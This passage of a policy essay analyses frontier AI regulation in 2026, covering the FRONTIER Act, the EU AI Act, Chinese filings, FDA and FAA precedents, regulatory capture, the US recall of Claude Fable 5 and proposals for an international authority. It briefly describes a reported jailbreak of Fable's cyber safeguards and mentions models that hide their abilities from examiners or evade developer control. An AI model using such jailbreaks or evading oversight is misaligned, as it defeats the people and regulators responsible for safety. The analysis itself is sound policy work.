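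Khan points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI could keep up with their releases. Suppose five developers each release a model every two months, and CAISI has one team that needs six weeks to evaluate each model. The developers would release 30 models a year, and the team would finish fewer than nine evaluations. Congress could fund more teams, but a later Congress could weaken the rule by cutting the budget.

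A deadline protects developers from a regulator that stalls, and OpenAI can argue that evaluations would still inform the public and the courts. Its plan also leaves developers liable for severe harms, though Khan notes that the plan gives little detail on how this would work. The FDA now has deadlines too, but a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one. OpenAI's proposal would bring back the rule that Congress abandoned after thalidomide, and the evaluator would not even have Kelsey's power to object.

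CAISI also needs a firmer legal basis. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's bill to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Khan warns that Congress might override state laws before the federal tests, definitions and assessors exist. The state laws require only disclosure and audits, but for a few years that would be more than the federal government required of developers.

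### What the FRONTIER Act would allow

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model. Its duties for large developers mostly follow the state laws. Developers would have to register, publish frameworks and risk assessments, and undergo a yearly audit like the one in Illinois. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day instead of $1,000.

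The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them at least every six months. This goes further than the Illinois audit because the assessor would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough, and the assessment would cover internal use. Under the bill, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard makes explicit the need to weigh lives against benefits, but it leaves the weighing to private assessors and does not address cases where one group benefits while another bears the risk.

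The developer could keep deploying while it answered the assessor's criticisms. The Secretary of Commerce, not the assessor, would have the power to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An assessor that found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary.

A suspension would go through these stages:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
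- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after that to decide. At the hearing, the government has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
- The Secretary may then issue a final order for 90 days and renew it any number of times, with a new finding on current facts each time.
- The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, which may overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

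If the developer waits until day 10 to ask for a hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain before the provisional order lapses. Once it lapses, the Secretary can't issue another for the same conduct unless the facts have materially changed. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The strength of this power depends on the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and it sets nearly the same threshold for catastrophic risk as California's SB 53. A Secretary could argue that a model qualifies if it creates such a risk today, even if the disaster might be years away. A developer would answer that "imminent" would then add almost nothing to the definition. Congress should settle this before a court has to, because the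 broad reading would let the government stop most dangerous models, while the narrow one might force it to wait until an attack was under way.

On either reading, the government has to show that the model is dangerous, whereas under approval regulation the developer has to show that it is safe. The two approaches give the same result when the evidence is clear, but when it is poor, as it often is for a new model, approval regulation keeps the model out of use while the FRONTIER Act allows its release. The Secretary might also learn of a model only on the day of its release, which is too late if the developer is publishing the weights.

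The bill would not require developers to get a federal license to release a model, but it would bar states from imposing any new requirement that developers get approval before release, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even though better training methods may let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

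The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argued that Congress should not pass the earlier draft as written, but a similar bill with narrower limits on the states and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The same could be said of the FRONTIER Act. Its emergency power would be a useful addition to a permit system but a poor substitute for one if the main danger is an irreversible release.

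The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). The day it was introduced, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on a separate House bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. A month later, Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia was still pressing for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). None of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

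### European and Chinese powers

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets developers release general-purpose models without permission. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets, or will meet, the threshold for "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model meets this threshold if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The developer must also test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

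The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it has serious and substantiated concerns about systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to fine a developer that refuses. The fine can be up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review it. The Commission's power to intervene doesn't depend on an imminent disaster, so it is broader than the power in the FRONTIER Act, if that act is read narrowly. But the Commission's power applies mainly after release, and the EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market.

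China comes closer to approval regulation. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company waits for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept its filing before launching. The agency had accepted 302 services by the end of 2024.

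The filing standards are unusually concrete. Under technical rules from 2024, a company draws at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The first risks on the list are political, such as content that undermines state power or "core socialist values". The filing process shows that a government can examine hundreds of AI services before launch. It is much weaker evidence that examiners could detect a model that hides its abilities, and the measures don't apply to systems a company uses only internally.

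### What happened at the FDA and the FAA

The usual complaint about drug regulators is that they are slow. Amodei estimates that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, but that includes the clinical trials. The agency's own review is much shorter, and it got faster when Congress funded more reviewers. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees in return for review deadlines. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress.

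The same report found little change in safety. Of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the fees, 3.1 percent were later withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with 3.5 percent in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, chance could easily explain the difference. But a 2008 study by Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data. If the finding holds, a deadline can lead reviewers to approve products too soon, even when missing it doesn't trigger automatic approval.

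Fourteen months would still be far too long for AI, given how much models improved between July and November 2026. A regulator could save time by examining a model during training, much as the FDA follows a drug through its trials. It would need enough staff to do that for every frontier developer at once.

The FAA shows what can happen when a regulator lacks that capacity. It has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying 96 percent of its own work, an agency official told The New York Times. The new Boeing 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made this software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

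In December 2018, between the two MAX crashes, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the plane could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded them only after China and the European Union had done so. It had the power to refuse all along, but had come to depend on Boeing for its understanding of the plane.

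The FAA's wider record is far better. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no large American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. But aviation regulators learned much of what they know from earlier crashes, and a regulator of highly capable AI may not be able to learn from its worst mistake.

The MAX matters for the American proposals because both Anthropic's plan and the FRONTIER Act could rely on private evaluators. These would at least be outsiders, whereas the people who certified the MAX worked for Boeing. But under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose and hire its assessor. Before 2008, banks similarly chose and paid the credit rating agencies that overrated their mortgage securities. Khan notes that since there are roughly five frontier developers, government examiners might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. As a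 compromise, the agency could assign the assessors and bill the developers.

### Capture and the protection of incumbents

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. A rule that keeps out competitors may be worth millions to each established firm but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the firms have a reason to lobby and the customers hardly notice. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new major airline to start since its creation in 1938.

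Critics of AI licensing expect the same thing to happen again, and they find it suspicious that the leading developers are asking for regulation. Stigler's theory fits OpenAI's plan fairly well, since the plan would replace several state laws with an evaluator that can't refuse a deployment. It fits Anthropic's plan less well, because few companies lobby to let a regulator block their own products. Anthropic might still expect to pass tests that its rivals fail.

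Compliance costs would probably be a minor obstacle for frontier developers. A developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $3.3 billion a year on AI on average, so a $20 million assessment would add about 0.6 percent. Smaller developers would face lighter duties, though Khan calls the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan a tollbooth for startups reaching the frontier.

Delay is a more serious barrier. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter showed with a mathematical model that a regulator can favor established firms even if nobody has captured it. The regulator knows more about firms it has dealt with before, so it can judge their products with more confidence, while newcomers face longer reviews. If OpenAI won approval faster than a startup, that would not prove capture, but the startup would still lose customers. The regulator could at least expose the problem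 by publishing review times for each developer, and it could assign extra staff to first-time applicants.

A political faction can also capture a regulator. The Secretary of Commerce serves at the president's pleasure and could suspend one company's model while sparing a friendlier rival's. The FRONTIER Act offers some protection by requiring the Secretary to explain each final order in writing, publish it with any necessary redactions and notify Congress within three days. But a developer without a constitutional claim can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order follows, and in this industry 45 days off the market could be very damaging. The threat of an order might be enough to make a company do what an administration wanted on an unrelated matter. Amodei asks for safeguards against favoritism, and an independent commission whose members the president couldn't freely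 dismiss would be one, if the courts allowed it.

Shared assumptions are harder to guard against than bribes or threats. Regulators can adopt an industry's outlook because they admire its people, move in the same circles and hope to work there, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls "cultural capture." AI regulators would be especially prone to it, since most people who can examine a frontier model have worked for a developer or could earn far more by joining one. Paying examiners more and making them wait before joining a developer would help, though a long wait would also make them harder to recruit.

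Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a different remedy in 1991. They would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with the industry and the power to sue, so that an industry would have to capture those groups as well as the regulator. For AI, such groups would need security clearances and their own technical staff. The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker version. State attorneys general could receive the assessors' reports and sue over violations, and Congress's auditors would report each year on whether the assessors were still independent of the industry.

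## Government control without a statute in the United States in 2026

In June 2026, the US government forced two of Anthropic's models off the market and persuaded OpenAI to hold back one of its own. No statute required either company to get permission to release a model, and an executive order that President Donald Trump signed the same month disclaimed any such requirement. Both restrictions ended within three weeks, but by then developers had good reason to think they needed the government's approval.

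### From Mythos to the June order

In April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a frontier model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. A model that finds software flaws can help people exploit them as well as repair them, so Anthropic limited access to partners it chose itself, through an initiative called Project Glasswing.

According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), by early May the White House was considering a formal review of all new models before release, though some officials wanted the government only to see the models first, without power to block them. On May 5 the administration announced that several developers had agreed to give CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, early access to their models.

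Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 that would have given the government up to 90 days to review a model. According to R&D World, he canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the venture capitalist David Sacks called him to argue that such a long review would slow American developers in their race with China. The version he signed on June 2 allows 30 days.

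The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text of the order, number 14409. It told agencies to set up a voluntary review within 60 days, along these lines:

1. The government tests models' cyber abilities by a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
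2. The developer of a covered model may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The review starts before even selected partners get the model, which is earlier than most proposals would require. But it covers only models that are good at hacking. A model that could evade its developer's control or help someone make a pathogen would not be reviewed if its cyber abilities fell below the threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers may decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

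Under the order, nothing in the section on this review authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This clause limits only what that section authorizes, so it is weaker than a promise not to block releases. Another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, including the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The export controls of June 12

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used that power. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred it from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no practical way to separate foreign users from American ones, so it shut off both models for all customers that night.

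The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that this had turned up a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

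This is the only detailed public account of the evidence, and Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial. If the account is accurate, withdrawing Fable did little to improve security, because attackers could have used another model. The government could have argued that a technique that exposes simple flaws might later expose serious ones, but it never did so in public.

A rule about nationality was also a poor response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal can use one as easily as a foreign spy. The directive worked as a full recall only because Anthropic couldn't apply it selectively and controlled the servers the models ran on.

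The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and customers began to regain access on July 1. By then Anthropic had held private talks with the White House. Fable came back with tighter safeguards and passed more requests to weaker models, according to Londoño's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to analyze and approve Fable 5 (webindia123, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). The department never explained why it had imposed the controls, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

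### GPT-5.6 and the partner lists

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26, while Anthropic's models were still offline. Instead, it released a limited preview to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said the government had asked it to do so. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government to make the model generally available as fast as it could. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which recounts these events, treats that clearance as the point when government approval became a formal practice.

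In mid-July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that got early access to their cyber models. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). If the sources are right, the government had taken over a choice that Anthropic had made alone in April.

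### The unpublished framework and the task force

The administration finished the framework for the voluntary review by its August 1 deadline but refused to disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Several senators wrote to ask for details. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The question about sharing matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had tested Fable before its launch.

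In the autumn, the administration put more emphasis on self-regulation. On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

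On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its charter, adopted on October 15, gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force warned developers that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents. One of its vice chairs, the defense official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to report hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

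The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks and "model control and accountability". That scope is broader than the June order's, which covered only cyber abilities. But *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The 120 days run until mid-February 2027, so more than half remained in early December.

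### What makes licensing de facto

De facto licensing exists when no law requires developers to get permission before a release, but they have good reason to expect that the government will stop or punish them if they release without it. A request alone doesn't create such a system, since a company can refuse it. A request becomes something like a license requirement when the company has seen the government stop or punish others for releasing without approval.

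| Feature of a license | United States, summer 2026 |
|---|---|
| Examination before release | Yes, for developers that took part |
| Power to keep a model out of use | Yes, through export controls |
| Control over who may use it | Reportedly, through approval of partner lists |
| Official clearance | Yes for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly for GPT-5.6 |
| Legal duty to apply | No |
| Published criteria | No |
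| Published reasons | No |
| Time limit | 30 days for the voluntary review, none for the export controls |
| Appeal | No procedure for AI releases |

The government therefore had most of the powers of a licensing agency but almost none of its duties. The system was also weaker than real licensing because developers had no duty to apply. A developer that had never talked to the government could still release a model, and officials could stop the release only if they noticed it and found a legal way to do so.

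The term "licensing" fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5. OpenAI waited for clearance before its broad launch, as a license applicant would. Anthropic had already released Fable 5, so the June 12 directive was a recall. It became part of a licensing system mainly because it influenced what other companies did next.

### The government's case

The administration faced a real danger. Mythos was good enough at hacking that Anthropic had restricted access to it, and the attack on Hugging Face followed in July. If a government suspects that a widely available model can help people hack hospitals or banks, and it already has a lawful way to act, it shouldn't have to wait for Congress.

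The administration also moved quickly. It signed the order about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos and stopped Fable ten days later, while Congress was still drafting legislation.

The White House says it doesn't approve releases. It describes the June order as a process for developers to "voluntarily share cutting-edge cyber models" (Fortune, 2026), which accurately reflects the order's text. The export controls did not legally contradict the order, because the order had left the Commerce Department's powers unchanged, though the *Center for American Progress* article calls them a stark contradiction of it.

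The denial is much less convincing as a description of what happened in June. Anthropic received a legal directive that it had to obey. Lutnick then said the government had helped approve Fable 5, and a cabinet secretary's account of his own department's decision is better evidence than a general statement that the program is voluntary. The denial is more convincing for OpenAI, which could lawfully have refused the request. But OpenAI had just seen the government shut down its main rival's best models, and it is hard to believe this didn't affect its answer.

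### Two critics with different remedies

The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian one, agree that the government created a disguised licensing system but disagree about what Congress should do.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to letting any president control releases alone and in secret. The government helps choose trusted partners, so it could, for example, secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. The center wants Congress to give the executive branch a clear power to restrict a model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each restriction and defend it in court, and Congress might be able to overturn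 it.

Londoño, writing for Cato, opposes an "FDA for AI" because he expects it to be captured and to punish companies the government dislikes. But he thinks the White House's approach might be even worse. The FDA follows an established process and decides on technical grounds, whereas nobody outside the government knows why it judged Fable too dangerous to sell or why it later judged it safe again. He wants a statute that sets clear rules for significant risks only and firmly limits the regulators.

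The two proposals could be combined, since a temporary power to restrict a model could apply only to a short list of grave risks. The deeper disagreement is over how much else the government should do. The Center for American Progress would also have Congress prohibit the most harmful uses of AI and address job losses, while Londoño wants to avoid burdening the industry. His proposal also has a serious gap, since he leaves unclear whether the government could stop a release. Without that power, a narrow statute would have left officials with the same improvised tools they used in June.

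Both critics suggest that the government punishes companies that don't cooperate. The Fable case is weak evidence for this, because Anthropic had spent weeks testing the model with the government before the launch, and the government recalled it anyway. If anything, developers learned that taking part in the voluntary review would not protect them.

### Mandate, reasons, appeal and favoritism

The June 12 directive had some mandate, since voters elected the president and Congress gave the Commerce Department its export powers in a 2018 law. But Congress gave the department those powers to control exports, and the directive also took a model away from Americans. The government needed no special mandate to make its request about GPT-5.6 if OpenAI was free to refuse, but after June 12 the company could reasonably doubt that it was.

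The government did worst on giving reasons. It classified its tests and thresholds, kept its framework secret and gave no specifics in its letter to Anthropic. This closely resembles the hypothetical elected government that grants and refuses permits by secret criteria. Some secrecy was justified, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the government could still have said what kind of harm it feared, how likely it thought it was and what Anthropic would have to change.

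Anthropic also had no good way to appeal. The 2018 law exempts decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agency actions, although a company can still bring constitutional claims. The June order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue under it if the government kept a model for longer than 30 days. Anthropic negotiated instead, which is easier for a large company with lawyers in Washington than for a startup. People who thought the government had allowed Fable to return too soon had no formal way to object.

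Favoritism is harder to judge. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February and was trying in court to label it a "supply chain risk". According to Londoño, another private company made the complaint about the jailbreak. The treatment was also unequal, since Anthropic lost all its customers for two models, while OpenAI kept a small group of partners for its new one and reportedly got clearance in 12 days.

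There are innocent explanations, though. Fable was already in public use when the government heard about the jailbreak, whereas GPT-5.6 had not yet launched, so a quiet request was enough. The White House was also working in the spring on guidance that would let agencies adopt new Anthropic models despite the Pentagon's label, which doesn't suggest that it was trying to ruin the company. The public evidence doesn't prove favoritism. But a government that publishes neither criteria nor reasons can't show that it treated two rivals alike. Since a company can lose its lead in a few weeks off the market, that is a good reason to distrust the system, even if every decision was honest.

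### How fast the government acted

The episode weakens one objection to national control, that governments are too slow for AI. Officials took a model out of use within hours of sending a letter and cleared it for use again in 18 days. The FDA takes far longer to review a new drug.

It is much weaker evidence that a government can examine a frontier model properly in that time. The public doesn't know what tests officials ran on Fable between June 12 and June 30, or whether they tested it at all before stopping it. Fable's new safeguards may have fixed a serious problem, or its developer may have added them to end a dispute over a trivial one. The government was also far slower to produce rules than to intervene. Both interventions came before the framework existed, and the administration still hadn't published the framework more than ten weeks after finishing it.

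In June, the government could have acted just as fast under better procedures. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would let it stop an urgent danger immediately but then require it to give the developer a hearing and, for a longer restriction, written reasons. Under a rule like that, the government would have had to explain itself while Fable was still offline.

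## The case for an international authority

When the US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market in June 2026, it decided for the model's users in every country, and it decided for them again when it let the model return. An international authority would give other countries a part in such decisions. The argument for one runs as follows:

1. A system more capable than humans could do grave harm far outside the country that permits it.
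2. Most of the people it could harm have no vote in that country.
3. No country can safely wait alone, because others may go ahead.
4. So a body that acts for all countries should decide.

### Harm across borders

Governments can already keep some AI products out of their countries. In 2023, an order from Italy's privacy regulator led OpenAI to withdraw ChatGPT from the country for about four weeks. National law can also deal with many of AI's harms, such as unfair hiring software, where they occur.

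A national ban doesn't protect a country from an AI system that people elsewhere use as a weapon or that has escaped its developer's control. If someone used an AI system to design a pathogen, the disease would also reach countries that had banned the system. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes a global regulator with binding powers, partly because one country's AI policy affects others. It also acknowledges that some uses of AI involve national security, where governments are least willing to give up control.

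The premise therefore applies to catastrophic risks but not to many ordinary ones. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) similarly proposes that an international agency focus on existential risk and leave other issues, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries.

### Decisions without a vote

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a referendum of all American voters would leave out nearly everyone a release might harm. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in November 2026 that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026).

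Critics can reply that foreigners rarely get a vote on decisions that affect them. The Federal Reserve's interest rates affect borrowers on every continent, yet hardly anyone wants a world central bank. But other governments can respond to a rise in interest rates, and the Federal Reserve can reverse it. If an AI system escapes control after its release, other governments may be unable to respond, and the country that authorized it may be unable to reverse the decision.

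An international authority would normally give votes to governments rather than people, so citizens of a dictatorship would have no say over their own delegate. Giving each country an equal vote would also give people in small countries far more influence than people in large ones. The 97 smallest members of the United Nations are a majority of its 193 states but have less than 4 percent of the world's population. Foreigners' lack of a vote is a good reason to give them some say, but it doesn't show that a body of governments would give it to them fairly.

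### Waiting alone

Developers say they can slow their own work but not their rivals'. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) argues that the same is true of countries, and that each country therefore moves faster than any of them thinks wise.

A country that is ahead can delay deployment for a while without losing its lead. If American developers led Chinese ones by six months, the United States could spend five months on testing and still be first. But nobody knows exactly how large the lead is, thieves could eliminate it by stealing a model's weights, and a few months may not be enough to make a dangerous system safe.

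How strong an authority would have to be depends on what the leading countries want. Imagine two countries that can each wait or race. For either one, the outcome is worth 3 if both wait, 1 if both race and 0 if it waits while the other races. If racing alone is worth 4, because winning matters more than the danger, each country will race whatever the other does, and only a penalty can stop it. If racing alone is worth 2, because an unsafe system also endangers the winner, a country does better to wait whenever

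3p > 2p + (1 − p), or equivalently p > 1/2,

where p is the chance that the other country waits. Inspectors might then be enough, since their reports could convince each side that the other was waiting.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that US labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. But in the same interview, he praised an agreement between Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Governments that make such an agreement see at least some dangers as shared.

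Even if all three premises hold, they are not enough to show that an international body should rule on particular systems, because countries could adopt the same rules and leave national regulators to apply them.

### An agency that inspects and licenses

OpenAI's 2023 proposal comes closest to international authorization. It would create "something like an IAEA" (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites). For any project above a certain level of capability or computing power, the authority could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. It could find such projects by tracking chips and electricity use.

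The 2023 proposal gives a world agency more power than OpenAI's 2026 plan for American regulation gives the federal evaluator. Under the 2026 plan, the evaluator could not block a release. The 2023 proposal concerned more capable systems, which explains some of the difference. It is also easier for a company to support a strong regulator that doesn't exist yet.

At the IAEA, a board of 35 governments takes most decisions by simple majority, and no member has a veto. Thirteen seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and all member states elect the other 22. OpenAI did not propose a voting rule, but if an AI agency worked the same way, its board could refuse a deployment over the objections of the developer's own government. That government would still have to enforce the refusal. If it didn't, the board could turn to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia,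 Britain and France each have a veto.

A government with a veto can keep a system out of use if deployment requires prior approval, but it can shield its own company if the authority can only order recalls. Sanctions require a Security Council resolution, so the United States and China could each block sanctions against themselves for ignoring the authority.

### Certification of countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. National regulators would decide on each system, and the organization would check whether each country's rules met international standards and were enforced. Certified countries would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips.

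Aviation is a precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for national regulators, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assesses whether countries meet them. In January 2014, the FAA downgraded India's rating, which barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. India hired more inspectors and regained its rating in April 2015. The penalty put pressure on the Indian government without requiring foreign officials to ground planes in India.

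*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that a few major countries could begin without waiting for the rest. These countries would agree on standards among themselves, though the proposal doesn't specify a voting rule. One of its models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force decides by consensus, so in practice any member can block a decision.

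Certification would work best against a country with persistently lax rules. It would do little about a single dangerous release, since a country might not lose its certificate until months after its regulator let a developer publish the weights. Customs officers would also struggle to tell which goods were made using uncertified AI. And the proposal excludes systems that states build for military or intelligence purposes, so a government could avoid the rules by moving its most capable system into a military program.

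### A coalition of democracies

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would start with a coalition of democracies. Members would coordinate their rules on biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, so that companies faced compatible standards and regulators could learn from one another. They would share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and defend one another against hostile AI. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. Countries less aligned with them could join later if they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

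Each member of the coalition would keep "full authority over its own affairs". Members would therefore not vote together on deployments, and any government could in effect exempt itself from any rule. If the United States approved a system that France considered too dangerous, France could only object and ban it at home.

The coalition would have power mainly over outsiders, through the supply of chips, and that power may weaken as the coalition uses it. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was still allowed to buy, as it tried to build its own, though he thought China was probably many years behind. A country that expects its rivals to use AI against it also has less reason to wait. Amodei's plan could make democracies safer by keeping them ahead, but unless the main outsider eventually joins, it doesn't solve the problem that no country can wait alone.

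| | IAEA-style agency | Certification of countries | Coalition of democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a system | The agency | National regulators | National regulators |
| Who votes | A board of 35 governments, if it copies the IAEA | Participating governments, by a rule not yet chosen | No common vote |
| Who can veto | Nobody on the board, but five countries in the Security Council | Every member, if decisions require consensus | Every member, over its own affairs |
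| How it would enforce a refusal | National action, then Security Council sanctions | Bans on imports and chip sales to the country | National law for members, denial of chips to outsiders |

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946, the United States tried to put a dangerous technology under international control when Bernard Baruch presented its plan for nuclear energy to the United Nations. A new authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, beginning with uranium mining, and would license and inspect all other nuclear work. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

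The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with countries banning and destroying nuclear weapons before they worked out the controls. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its monopoly while foreign inspectors surveyed Soviet territory. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto in a United Nations where the United States could usually count on a majority.

Neither side's actions built trust. The United States tested two atomic bombs in the Pacific that July, during the talks, and the Soviet Union was already building its own. In December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no practical effect, because the plan couldn't work without the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949.

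An American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead would probably strike Chinese leaders much as Baruch's plan struck Soviet leaders. Negotiators could reduce this problem by having both sides accept limits and inspections in small, simultaneous steps. AI has one advantage over the nuclear case, because a system that escapes control threatens the country that built it. But that danger will change leaders' behavior only if they believe in it.

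### What the IAEA can and cannot compel

The IAEA began as a more modest idea, which President Dwight Eisenhower proposed in December 1953. Its statute came into force in July 1957, but it gained wide inspection powers only later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required countries without nuclear weapons to put all their nuclear material under inspection. In 1997, after inspectors had discovered Iraq's secret weapons program, the agency's board approved a protocol that gave them better access to undeclared sites, but countries may decline to sign it.

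National regulators decide whether a reactor may operate, while the IAEA issues no licenses and checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Its history therefore supports international inspection of AI but offers no precedent for international permits. The agency can demand access from a country that has accepted inspections, but it can't enforce the demand. When North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, the agency's board reported it to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

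Still, the wider record is better than many people expected. President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb explain part of this, but inspections have also helped by letting countries check that their neighbors weren't building one.

The system was also unequal from the start. The five countries that the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers accept inspections only voluntarily. If an AI agency made the same exception for countries that already had the most capable systems, it would exempt the United States and probably China, the countries it would most need to inspect.

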